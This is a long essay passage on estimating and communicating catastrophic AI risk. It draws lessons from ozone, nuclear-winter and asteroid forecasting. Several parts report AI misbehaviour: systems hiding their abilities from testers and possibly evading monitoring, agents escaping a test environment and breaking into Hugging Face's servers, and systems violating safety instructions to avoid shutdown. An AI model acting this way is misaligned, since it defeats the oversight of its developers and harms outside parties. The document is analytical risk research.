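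Attackers, companies and governments may all react to estimates of AI risk, as governments did to the ozone forecasts, whereas calculating an asteroid's orbit doesn't change it. AI systems might react too, by recognising a test and hiding what they can do. Murray and colleagues point out that if a system hid its abilities, or testers failed to bring them out fully, every risk model that uses the test results would underestimate the risk.

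AI companies also hold much of the evidence. The British Antarctic Survey could measure ozone without anyone's permission, but outsiders can't see how often people try to misuse a chatbot unless its developer tells them. Developers may have legal or commercial reasons to keep quiet. Participants in the workshop suggested legal protection for those who disclose a risk before anyone has fixed it. They also wanted a neutral body to collect reports, like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began because companies were reluctant to share data directly with regulators.

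### Publishing every link

The TTAPS team had disclosed the inputs for its 100-megaton nuclear winter, so Levi and Rothman could show that the result depended on special ones. The counterpart for AI is to publish the value and source of each premise or parameter, along with any code. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* reports that the *AI 2027* scenario came with five appendices and the code for its simulations. That openness allowed titotal, who wrote the critique, to find the problem with the growth curve.

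Published models are also easier to check years later. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* discusses a 2020 model in which Ajeya Cotra estimated when human-level AI would arrive, based on how much computing power it might need. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox graded Davidson's model against data on what had happened since 2020.

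Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a timeline forecast that readers can redo by hand. Its main quantity is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at an AI company. They assume that uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate until a company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a target of 20. The time needed is

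5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028.

Readers who doubt one of these inputs can change it. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, though the staff may have overestimated. With the other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and an uplift of 4 moves it to autumn 2027. Better measurements of uplift could therefore settle a disagreement of about 20 months.

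The main argument against full publication is that it could help attackers. A model of a biological attack might identify the hardest step and estimate what would make it easier, whereas nobody could use an estimate of the fuel loading in Mumbai to start a nuclear war. Participants in Jackson's workshop therefore supported tiered disclosure, in which modellers share general findings widely and give the details only to trusted technical bodies. They thought the structure of a model was often more useful to others, and less sensitive, than its exact values.

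Critics who can see only the structure of an estimate can look for missing steps, but they can't redo the calculation. Someone independent of the developer would have to do that. Publishing every step therefore carries over well to timelines and to much of the work on cyberattacks, but only partly to biological weapons.

### Comparing models on the same inputs

The Los Alamos team ran its climate model with the usual 5 Tg of soot and showed that its dispute with the Rutgers group was about fires, not climate. The National Academies want to extend such comparisons to the whole chain from detonation to famine. They cite a catalogue of more than 30 intercomparison projects in climate science, some on subjects as narrow as sea ice.

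Carlsmith's reviewers kept the structure of his argument and changed the numbers. An intercomparison does nearly the opposite, giving different models the same inputs. For example, SaferAI and a team that builds larger Bayesian networks might both model the same ransomware gang, with the same AI system and the same data on past attacks. If their answers still differed by a factor of ten, the difference would come from how each team had connected the steps. Both teams could describe those steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological weapons or loss of control.

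In AI, people have so far mostly shared questions and definitions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts used common scenarios and a common scale of severity. Even the scale was hard to agree on. When the researchers raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss to $100 billion, they left a gap above severe losses, which stopped at $10 billion. The AI Digest asked forecasters a common set of questions about AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the results. Shared questions prevent disagreements that are only about words, but they don't show which steps in a causal chain people disagree about.

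Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. The nuclear winter teams of 1983 agreed partly because they used similar figures for soot. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives an AI example. The models' average answer was 10.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of them answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90 percent answered between 0 and 70 percent.

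Developers train language models on much of the same text, so more than 200 models may provide only a few independent estimates. This lack of independence is a problem for methods like SaferAI's, in which one AI system played five kinds of specialist. The more expensive models gave higher estimates, about 13 percent compared with 7 percent for the cheapest, which could reflect better reasoning or a difference in training.

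The AI Futures Project had a similar experience in August 2026, when it estimated the arrival of automated coding in three ways: from METR's time horizons, from coding uplift, and from AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that he was "struck" by how closely the three agreed, and he became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the parameters for all three, and they all fed into the same larger model.

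Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given that speedup less than a 4 percent chance.

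Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging several models, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters see new results every day, so they can give more weight to the models that have predicted well. Nobody can yet do this for models of AI catastrophe. A more practical suggestion from the same workshop is to check whether different models rank safeguards in the same order, even if their damage estimates differ widely. Ozone negotiators did something similar when they compared policies by chlorine levels.

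An intercomparison would mainly compare opinions if most of the links are opinions, as they are for loss of control. It would be more useful for cyberattacks, where teams have data to share.

### Counting the hazard

Astronomers were able to lower the estimated asteroid risk by counting because the number of large asteroids hardly changes in a century, telescopes can find nearly all of them, and astronomers can use the law of gravity to calculate where each one will be for about the next hundred years.

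None of these has a counterpart for AI. To assign probabilities to a set of disasters, analysts need a list of separate events that they can describe. Carpenter and colleagues point out that such lists take a long time to build, even for familiar harms. Medicine needed more than a century to develop the standard terms, tests and reporting systems that now let researchers count cases of liver damage from a drug. The MIT AI Risk Repository has a long list of AI risks, but many of them overlap.

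Analysts could try to estimate how many disasters their lists leave out, as Alan Harris did for asteroids by looking at repeat detections. Suppose one team lists 40 ways AI could cause a catastrophe, another lists 50, and 20 appear on both lists. If the teams worked independently and every scenario was equally easy to think of, the total would be

40 × 50 / 20 = 100.

The two lists contain 70 different scenarios, so 30 would be missing. But some scenarios are much easier to imagine, and both teams will think of those first. That increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Harris could correct for the same bias by simulation, but nobody knows enough about possible AI disasters to simulate a search for them.

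A list of AI systems would be much easier to complete than a list of asteroids, because few companies can build the most capable systems. This is the strongest argument for counting them, and a government would have good reasons to keep such a list. But astronomers who have ruled out an impact by a large asteroid usually don't need to check it again for decades, while testers who find an AI system harmless might have to start again a few months later, after its developer has given it new tools or released a successor.

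Counts of past incidents help estimate the risk of common harms such as ransomware. For catastrophes, relying on them can lead people to infer future risks only from past experience, which Carpenter's group calls the Lucretius problem. Counting past incidents therefore doesn't carry over as a way to lower the estimate of total AI risk.

### Testing parts of the chain

The Kuwait oil fires disproved the forecast that several hundred burning wells would cool much of South Asia, but they didn't show how a burning city would affect the climate. Ord and colleagues recommend tests of this kind. If a model also predicts smaller and more frequent disasters, researchers can check whether those occur as often as it implies.

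Murray and colleagues give an AI example in which a model implies a tenfold increase in yearly damage from cyberattacks. If consistent records then showed no increase, that would be strong evidence against the model, but it wouldn't show where the model went wrong. The tenfold increase might come from twice as many attackers, each making two and a half times as many attempts, with each attempt twice as likely to succeed. Any of these estimates could be wrong, or defenders might have improved just as fast.

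Controlled trials can isolate one link in the chain. Active Site's trial showed that mid-2025 chatbots helped beginners in the laboratory less than forecasters had expected. It didn't test whether chatbots help trained biologists or measure how many people would want to make a virus. In an earlier exercise by the research organization RAND, teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack, and access to a chatbot made little difference to their plans. Carpenter and his co-authors ask whether the same teams might later have found a deadlier weapon.

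Modelers should state what they expect before a test, so that the result can count against their model. SaferAI hopes to do this by registering predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps hackers. One of its models already implies that each criminal group will carry out many more attacks combining ransomware with data theft once AI can solve nearly all of a benchmark called BountyBench. Security firms could observe whether this happens.

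Even then, the data may be hard to interpret. AI abilities and attack rates are both rising, so it is difficult to tell how much of the rise in attacks is due to AI. The usual databases of software flaws don't record whether AI helped an attacker. And as criminals adopt AI, researchers will find it harder to estimate how the same attacks would have gone without it.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that have not happened, whereas cybersecurity experts can consult decades of records. The lack of attacks sets only a loose upper limit on the risk. Thirty years without a deliberate attack that killed more than 100,000 people would be reasonably consistent with any yearly probability up to about 10 percent. Forecasters' median estimate for accidental and deliberate epidemics together was only 0.3 percent, so the lack of attacks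 is little evidence for or against it.

Partial tests are probably the most valuable of the six practices for AI, since they can show that a specific claim is wrong. Their main weakness is that results about AI soon go out of date. The Kuwait measurements still apply to burning oil wells, but a trial of mid-2025 chatbots is weak evidence about those of 2027. Researchers would need to repeat the important trials, which take months, with each new generation.

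### Checking revisions for drift

The rule from the asteroid forecasts, that tomorrow's expected probability should equal today's, applies to AI risk too. Carlsmith uses it in *Predictable updating about AI risk* as a test for people who consider the danger small. Anyone who puts the risk at 1 percent should see a less than 50 percent chance of ever raising that estimate to 2 percent, and a less than 10 percent chance of ever raising it to 10 percent. If either increase seems more likely to them than that, they should raise their estimate now.

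Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk rose from 5 percent in 2021 to more than 10 percent in 2022. A consistent forecaster can have as much as a 50 percent chance of doubling an estimate at some point, so one such change isn't a sign of a mistake.

A longer rise might not be one either. Pruss (2023) retells a puzzle by the philosopher Alan Hájek about a cable technician who will come between 8 am and 4 pm, with every time equally likely. At 8 am, the chance of an afternoon visit is 1/2. If nobody has come by 10 am, it is 2/3. The customer can be certain that the figure will rise for at least a while. But there is a 1 in 4 chance that the technician comes before 10 am, in which case the figure drops to zero. The average at 10 am is

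3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2,

the same as at the start.

*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* questions the common advice that people whose worry about AI has grown slowly for years should jump to where the trend is heading. The puzzle shows one way they could be reasonable. Their estimate may have risen a little each year because something that would have lowered it sharply, such as a breakthrough in making AI safe, could have happened that year and didn't.

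The rule also doesn't apply to median dates, which forecasters publish more often than probabilities. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance of happening each year. The median date is then about six and a half years away. If the event hasn't happened a year later, the median is still about six and a half years away, so the forecast date is now a year later even though the forecaster made no mistake. To check for drift, forecasters should keep publishing the probability of the same event by the same date.

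Few do this for AI. The AI Futures Project publishes the history of its forecasts, which moved later during 2025 and then earlier in all three updates of 2026. Three moves in the same direction are weak evidence of bias, especially since the milestones changed. Since August 2026, the project's forecasts have assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments slow it down, nobody will be able to score those forecasts, just as nobody could score the ozone forecasts after the Montreal Protocol.

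Short-term forecasts offer better evidence of a shared bias. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, AI experts, the public and Todd himself had all expected slower progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on a difficult mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems.

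These errors are not independent. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024, and that his early forecasts assumed the pace would fall about halfway back to the old rate. Other forecasters may have made the same assumption, so a dozen apparent mistakes may be closer to one shared mistake. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. The record is a good reason to raise forecasts of AI abilities, but it doesn't show that forecasts of catastrophe are too low.

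### Allowing for error in the model

The last practice is to allow for the possibility that the whole argument is wrong. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the formula given earlier from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

One of their examples is a safety report on a particle collider in New York State. Physicists had estimated that each year the collider ran, it had a less than 2 in a billion chance of turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

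The argument turned out to be flawed because it relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, and nobody would be alive to notice if it hadn't. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this after the collider had been running for five years, and their estimate of the risk was even lower. So a conclusion that something is safe can hold up even when the argument for it has a serious flaw.

Suppose a model of some AI disaster gives a probability of 1 in a million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1 percent. Then

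P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 1 in 90,000. That is 11 times the model's figure, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possible flaw.

The formula can also lower an estimate. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance of catastrophe, a reader has 30 percent confidence in the model, and the risk is 5 percent otherwise. Then

P(X) = 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 21.5 percent.

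In both cases, doubt about the model moves the answer towards whatever the reader would believe without it.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* observes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". A small chance that the reasoning behind them is flawed makes little difference to most of these estimates, but it matters more for sceptics' estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement, the sceptics' median was 0.12 percent and the worried group's was 20 percent. If members of both groups accepted a 10 percent chance that their reasoning was flawed, and put the risk at 5 percent if it was, the medians would become about 0.6 and 18.5 percent. The gap would shrink from a factor of about 170 to about 30.

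Some forecasters already correct informally for model error. Halstead thought the AI Futures Project's August model was too confident, and lowered its probability of automated coding by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent. A weighted average gives the same result for someone who has 80 percent confidence in the model and would otherwise put the chance at 20 percent. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes, but METR's findings three months later suggested that the model had been too slow. When forecasters don't know which way a model is wrong, it is usually safer to widen the range than to move the whole forecast in one direction.

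SaferAI's published models make no such correction. Bayesian networks often include a "leak", a small probability that the outcome occurs by some route that the modellers left out. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak is important, but set it to zero for simplicity. Doing so may change little for ransomware, where the usual routes are well known, but it could leave out most of the risk of a rare catastrophe. If the listed routes have a total probability of 1 in 10,000 and the unlisted ones 1 in 1,000, the true probability is 11 times the model's estimate.

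The formula's weak point is still the risk if the argument is flawed, because people can choose almost any value for it. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticizes arguments that give an implausible claim a substantial probability without new evidence. The same criticism applies to anyone who picks 1 percent and then treats 1 in 90,000 as a finding.

Ord and his co-authors considered a similar objection, that their method might forbid even dropping a pencil. They replied that when nobody can suggest how an action would destroy the world, not acting seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. People have suggested how advanced AI might destroy the world, so this reply isn't enough to dismiss the risk, but they still have to argue for how large it is.

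The formula is therefore most useful as a warning about figures close to 0 or 100 percent. Better evidence about the argument would help more than a better guess at the correction. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations. They also recommend that one team try to show a danger while another assesses the risk objectively.

They also recommend making several independent arguments for safety. A safety study of the Large Hadron Collider gave reasons why any tiny black holes it made should evaporate. It then argued that even if they didn't evaporate, they would be harmless, because cosmic rays would create similar black holes in very dense stars, and those stars have survived. An AI developer might similarly argue that its system can't carry out a certain attack, that its safeguards would block an attempt, and that its monitoring would catch one. But these arguments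 are less independent than they look, because a system that could hide its abilities from testers might also be able to evade the monitoring.

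## Which rules for public statements carry over to AI?

A careful estimate can still mislead people if someone announces it badly. In 1998 Brian Marsden publicized an asteroid warning before other institutions had checked it, and in 1983 Carl Sagan claimed more in a newspaper than his group's paper supported. These episodes and the ozone negotiations suggest four rules: get an independent check before announcing, use a common scale, have a standing body make regular assessments, and claim no more in public than the technical work supports. Two researchers have already modelled a scale for AI and other catastrophes on the asteroid scale. Applying the other three rules to AI is an inference.

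### Who could check a developer's figure?

If a company announced a 1 in 10,000 chance that its new AI system would enable a catastrophic attack within a year, anyone with a copy of the calculation could redo the arithmetic. To repeat the tests behind it, an outsider would also need access to the system. Some of the inputs would be judgements, such as how many people want to carry out such an attack. JPL took only hours to refute the claim that the asteroid 1997 XF11 might hit the Earth in 2028, but experts who disagreed with these judgements couldn't refute them that quickly.

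Regulators haven't settled what counts as a good risk calculation. According to Jackson and colleagues, companies that sign the Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act agree to estimate and model the risks of their most advanced systems with "state of the art" methods, which the Code doesn't define. SB 53, California's law on catastrophic AI risk, also doesn't specify most of the methods. An auditor would have no agreed standard for deciding whether an estimate of 1 in 10,000 was reasonable.

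The US government relies on voluntary checks. Under an order President Trump signed in mid-2026, developers can give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems. The government has no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

In September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a broader accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor also checks the monitoring, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally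 binding.

The companies have since agreed to deadlines of 31 December 2026 for forming the internal teams and hiring the auditors, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for their controls. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

These auditors will check whether the controls work, not whether anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe is right. This task is narrower but more manageable, because an auditor can test a control by trying to get past it. If a company's low estimate of risk depends on a control that fails, the estimate is probably too low. Each company hires its own auditor, which is an obvious weakness.

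An outside check can also be too limited for the problem. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits, to assess the agents' behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR's review would be brief and answer a specific set of questions rather than investigate every cause. METR stated these limits openly, which makes it harder to present the review as an all-clear.

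Checking takes time, and the asteroid cases show that delay has drawbacks too. Astronomers now share observations daily but compare their calculations before posting a serious warning. AI developers could also treat observations and conclusions differently. If a company's system has broken into someone's servers, the company should disclose that at once, but it can wait for a second opinion before claiming what the incident means for future systems.

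### What would an AI scale measure?

*Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2017) proposes a scale modelled on the Torino Scale. Each hazard gets one of six colours, from white to purple, based mainly on the probability that it will cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Turchin and Denkenberger rated AI red, the second-highest level. They rated full-scale nuclear war and synthetic biology orange, natural pandemics and global warming yellow, and asteroids green.

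They thought precise probabilities of extinction were misleading because the evidence could support only a rough order of magnitude. They cited a survey that put the chance of extinction this century at 19 percent as an example of meaningless precision. They proposed using probability bands that each cover a factor of 100, and argued that this loses little because people would prepare in nearly the same way for an asteroid with a 5 percent chance of hitting the Earth as for one with a 25 percent chance.

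Even these bands are too narrow for the disagreement about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of worried and sceptical forecasters, the two groups' medians differed by a factor of about 170, so they would always get different colours. The answers of Carlsmith and his reviewers spanned a factor of almost four million, and would spread over at least four of the six colours if each covered a factor of 100. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledged that expert estimates for AI sometimes run from "inevitable" to "impossible".

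The scale also depends on conversions that have little support. To put smaller disasters on a scale of extinction risk, Turchin and Denkenberger assumed that any global catastrophe has at least a 1 in 100 chance of leading to extinction. Just before this, they quote an estimate by Luke Oman, one of the Rutgers group's climate modellers, that a nuclear winter with 150 Tg of soot would have between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. The probability they assumed is 100 to 1,000 times higher, enough to move a hazard up at least one colour.

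The Torino Scale rates an asteroid by the probability and energy of an impact. Astronomers can calculate both, and they know that most warnings will drop to zero. Nobody can calculate the probability or severity of a disaster for AI as a whole, or say that a high rating would probably drop to zero within a few weeks.

Later work has mostly tried to describe particular dangers. Jackson and colleagues discuss a framework by Wisakanto and others in which assessors trace how an AI system's features could lead to harm, place each risk in a band, record their assumptions, and combine the results in a report card. Another system scores security flaws in AI software. Developers have thresholds for restricting a model, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), but each company defines its own internally, so the public can't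 use them to compare companies.

A scale for incidents would be easier to agree on, because two raters with the same records should arrive at similar scores. Nuclear regulators already rate accidents from 0 to 7 after they happen. Raters could score an AI incident like the Hugging Face breach on what the agents reached, how long they ran before people stopped them, and what damage they did. Such a scale would help journalists tell a minor incident from a serious one, but a run of low scores would not show that a catastrophe was unlikely.

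### Panels without a treaty

Two international groups now assess AI regularly. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit in Britain, and its second full edition came out in February 2026. The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The table compares these groups with the panels that advised governments on ozone.

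| | Ozone panels, from 1988 | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Specialists from many countries | More than 100 experts, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair | 40 experts, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs |
| Subject | Science, effects and technology relevant to the treaty | Abilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Benefits, risks and effects of AI, except military uses |
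| Schedule | At least every four years | About once a year | Every year, with short briefs in between |
| Evidence | Research, and measurements from ground stations, satellites and aircraft | Existing research, with comments from AI companies | Existing research |
| Link to binding rules | Members of the treaty must use the assessments to review its limits | None | None; it informs a UN meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

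The UN panel's members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries, according to Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. They serve in a personal capacity, and the UN doesn't approve their findings, whereas governments approve the summaries of the IPCC's climate reports. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, too much government involvement can damage a panel's scientific credibility, but governments may ignore a panel that is completely isolated from them.

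Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The bloc wanted governments to have a larger role, and rich countries opposed this. Nearly everyone wanted to keep the panel independent of technology companies, but Oweke doubts this is possible, since four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones. Excluding such people would also have a drawback, because companies hold so much of the evidence.

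The two AI groups are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report several times. If both reach the same conclusion, governments should not count it as two separate findings.

The UN panel is right to report more often than the ozone panels did. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of 3 to 8 between yearly reports and more than 100 over four years.

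Working quickly leaves the panel less time for review. It first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the panel's briefs get less scrutiny than its main reports. The panel released the first brief in September as an "advance unedited version". Its next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* (2026) page.

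Independent measurements and a treaty with limits that governments could tighten made the ozone panels useful, and more frequent reports can't replace them. A General Assembly resolution doesn't oblige an AI company to share its records. The UN panel can give governments a shared account of the evidence, but no treaty sets numerical limits for AI, so there is no equivalent of the meeting at which countries agreed to phase out CFCs.

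The panel's mandate also excludes military matters. It is not allowed to assess autonomous weapons, and it considers chemical and biological risks out of scope where they involve military use. Anyone who quotes its findings as an assessment of all catastrophic AI risk is therefore claiming more than the panel did.

### Two warnings and a reassurance

The panel's July report is cautious about catastrophe. It describes AI systems violating their safety instructions in the laboratory to avoid shutdown, and warns that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also lists questions the panel could not answer confidently, including how much AI increases the risk that someone deliberately starts a pandemic.

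Bengio's statement to the press was shorter and more alarming. He said that, as AI improves, science "currently cannot guarantee" that it "will not cause catastrophic harm", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The report supports this, but the statement claims very little, because it would be true whether the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 2. Marsden's phrase "not entirely out of the question" had the same fault. Bengio could have added that the panel did not yet know how large the danger from malicious users was.

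Some later accounts went further than the report. The news outlet Rudaw began its story by saying that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down, without mentioning that this happened in laboratory tests. The Jerusalem Post changed the meaning of the warning in its web title, *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*. In a United Nations press release, the official Amandeep Singh Gill called the findings on inequality "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". But the panel had reviewed existing studies rather than repeating them, and its members did not have to agree with every point.

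The September brief dealt with the Hugging Face breach. In the United Nations press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents did break into real servers, though they started from a test. The release also stated that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a broad conclusion to draw from one incident and some laboratory research.

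The same release contains the qualifications. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It defined loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, and in this case people did stop the agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. The panel followed the fourth rule imperfectly, but better than Sagan, whose readers had to find a different publication to learn about the ocean correction.

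The panel responds to calls to wait by saying that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which good evidence may arrive too late to use. Sagan made much the same argument about nuclear winter. The argument is a good reason to publish early and to act on incomplete evidence, but it doesn't justify making the evidence sound more complete than it is.

Reassurances should meet the same standard. In December 2026 the White House said that its task force and six companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries about cryptography by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, quotes this conclusion but no evidence for it.

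The assessment may well be correct. But it ruled out only "immediate and widespread" danger, so there could still be a weakness that would take a few years to exploit or that affected only some systems. Readers need to know which systems are at risk and for how long. AI companies' part in the reassurance also matters, because they have an interest in how the public sees their discoveries.

### Who gains from a warning or a dismissal?

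AI developers want customers and governments to trust them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms of the September accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But developers can also benefit from sounding alarmed, because a warning that a system is dangerous also implies to customers that it is powerful. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic limited its Mythos model to trusted partners such as large technology companies and banks, then added another 150 organizations. Anthropic may have been sincere about the danger, but an outsider can't tell from the announcement alone.

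A developer can also understate a risk without saying anything false. Participants in Jackson's workshop thought that many AI risk models give a lower bound, because they cover only a fraction of possible scenarios. A developer that published such a lower bound as its total risk would mislead people even if every calculation was correct.

Campaigners choose their messages for effect too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) recommends engaging the public through everyday concerns such as jobs, relationships and mental health, and suggests this could create "policy demand" for measures that reduce AI risks more broadly. This approach, almost the opposite of Sagan's, avoids exaggerating catastrophe, and the everyday harms deserve attention anyway. But if a campaign's organizers care most about extinction and talk mainly about jobs, their supporters may not know the campaign's main aim.

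Sceptics and forecasters face weak penalties for mistakes. Someone who dismisses a rare catastrophe will probably look right for years, even if the true risk is unacceptable. A forecaster who predicts a dramatic date gets attention immediately and may revise the date before anyone can check it. UN bodies have interests too, and Oweke describes them competing for mandates and shrinking donor money. As with the Marshall Institute and nuclear winter, these interests are reasons to check a claim, not evidence that it is false.

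Some wording also hides who is responsible. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticizes the panel's definition of AI for leaving out the people who develop and train it, even though the panel's report elsewhere attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. A warning about an asteroid can describe the hazard alone because nobody designed it, but a useful warning about AI should also identify who could reduce the risk.

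### A warning can change the risk

The ozone warnings led governments to cut emissions, but a warning about AI might speed up its development. A company or government that hears very powerful AI is two years away may slow down, or it may hurry to build the AI before a rival does. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger, because nobody can observe the same two years without the warning.

The 2026 accord is slight evidence of restraint. Mascellino reports that its provision on models that break into other systems came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their own models had reached beyond their test environments. The companies disclosed specific failures and then promised specific controls, but the promises are voluntary, and the companies did not agree to slow down.

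A warning about a failed safeguard probably gives rivals less reason to race than a prediction of enormous power, because they learn what to fix rather than what they might win. Scientists can also state what would happen under different policies, as the 1989 ozone assessment did. The Forecasting Research Institute's first epidemic survey did this for AI by reporting the risk with and without safeguards and DNA screening. Governments can compare the two figures to see how much the experts think those measures would help.
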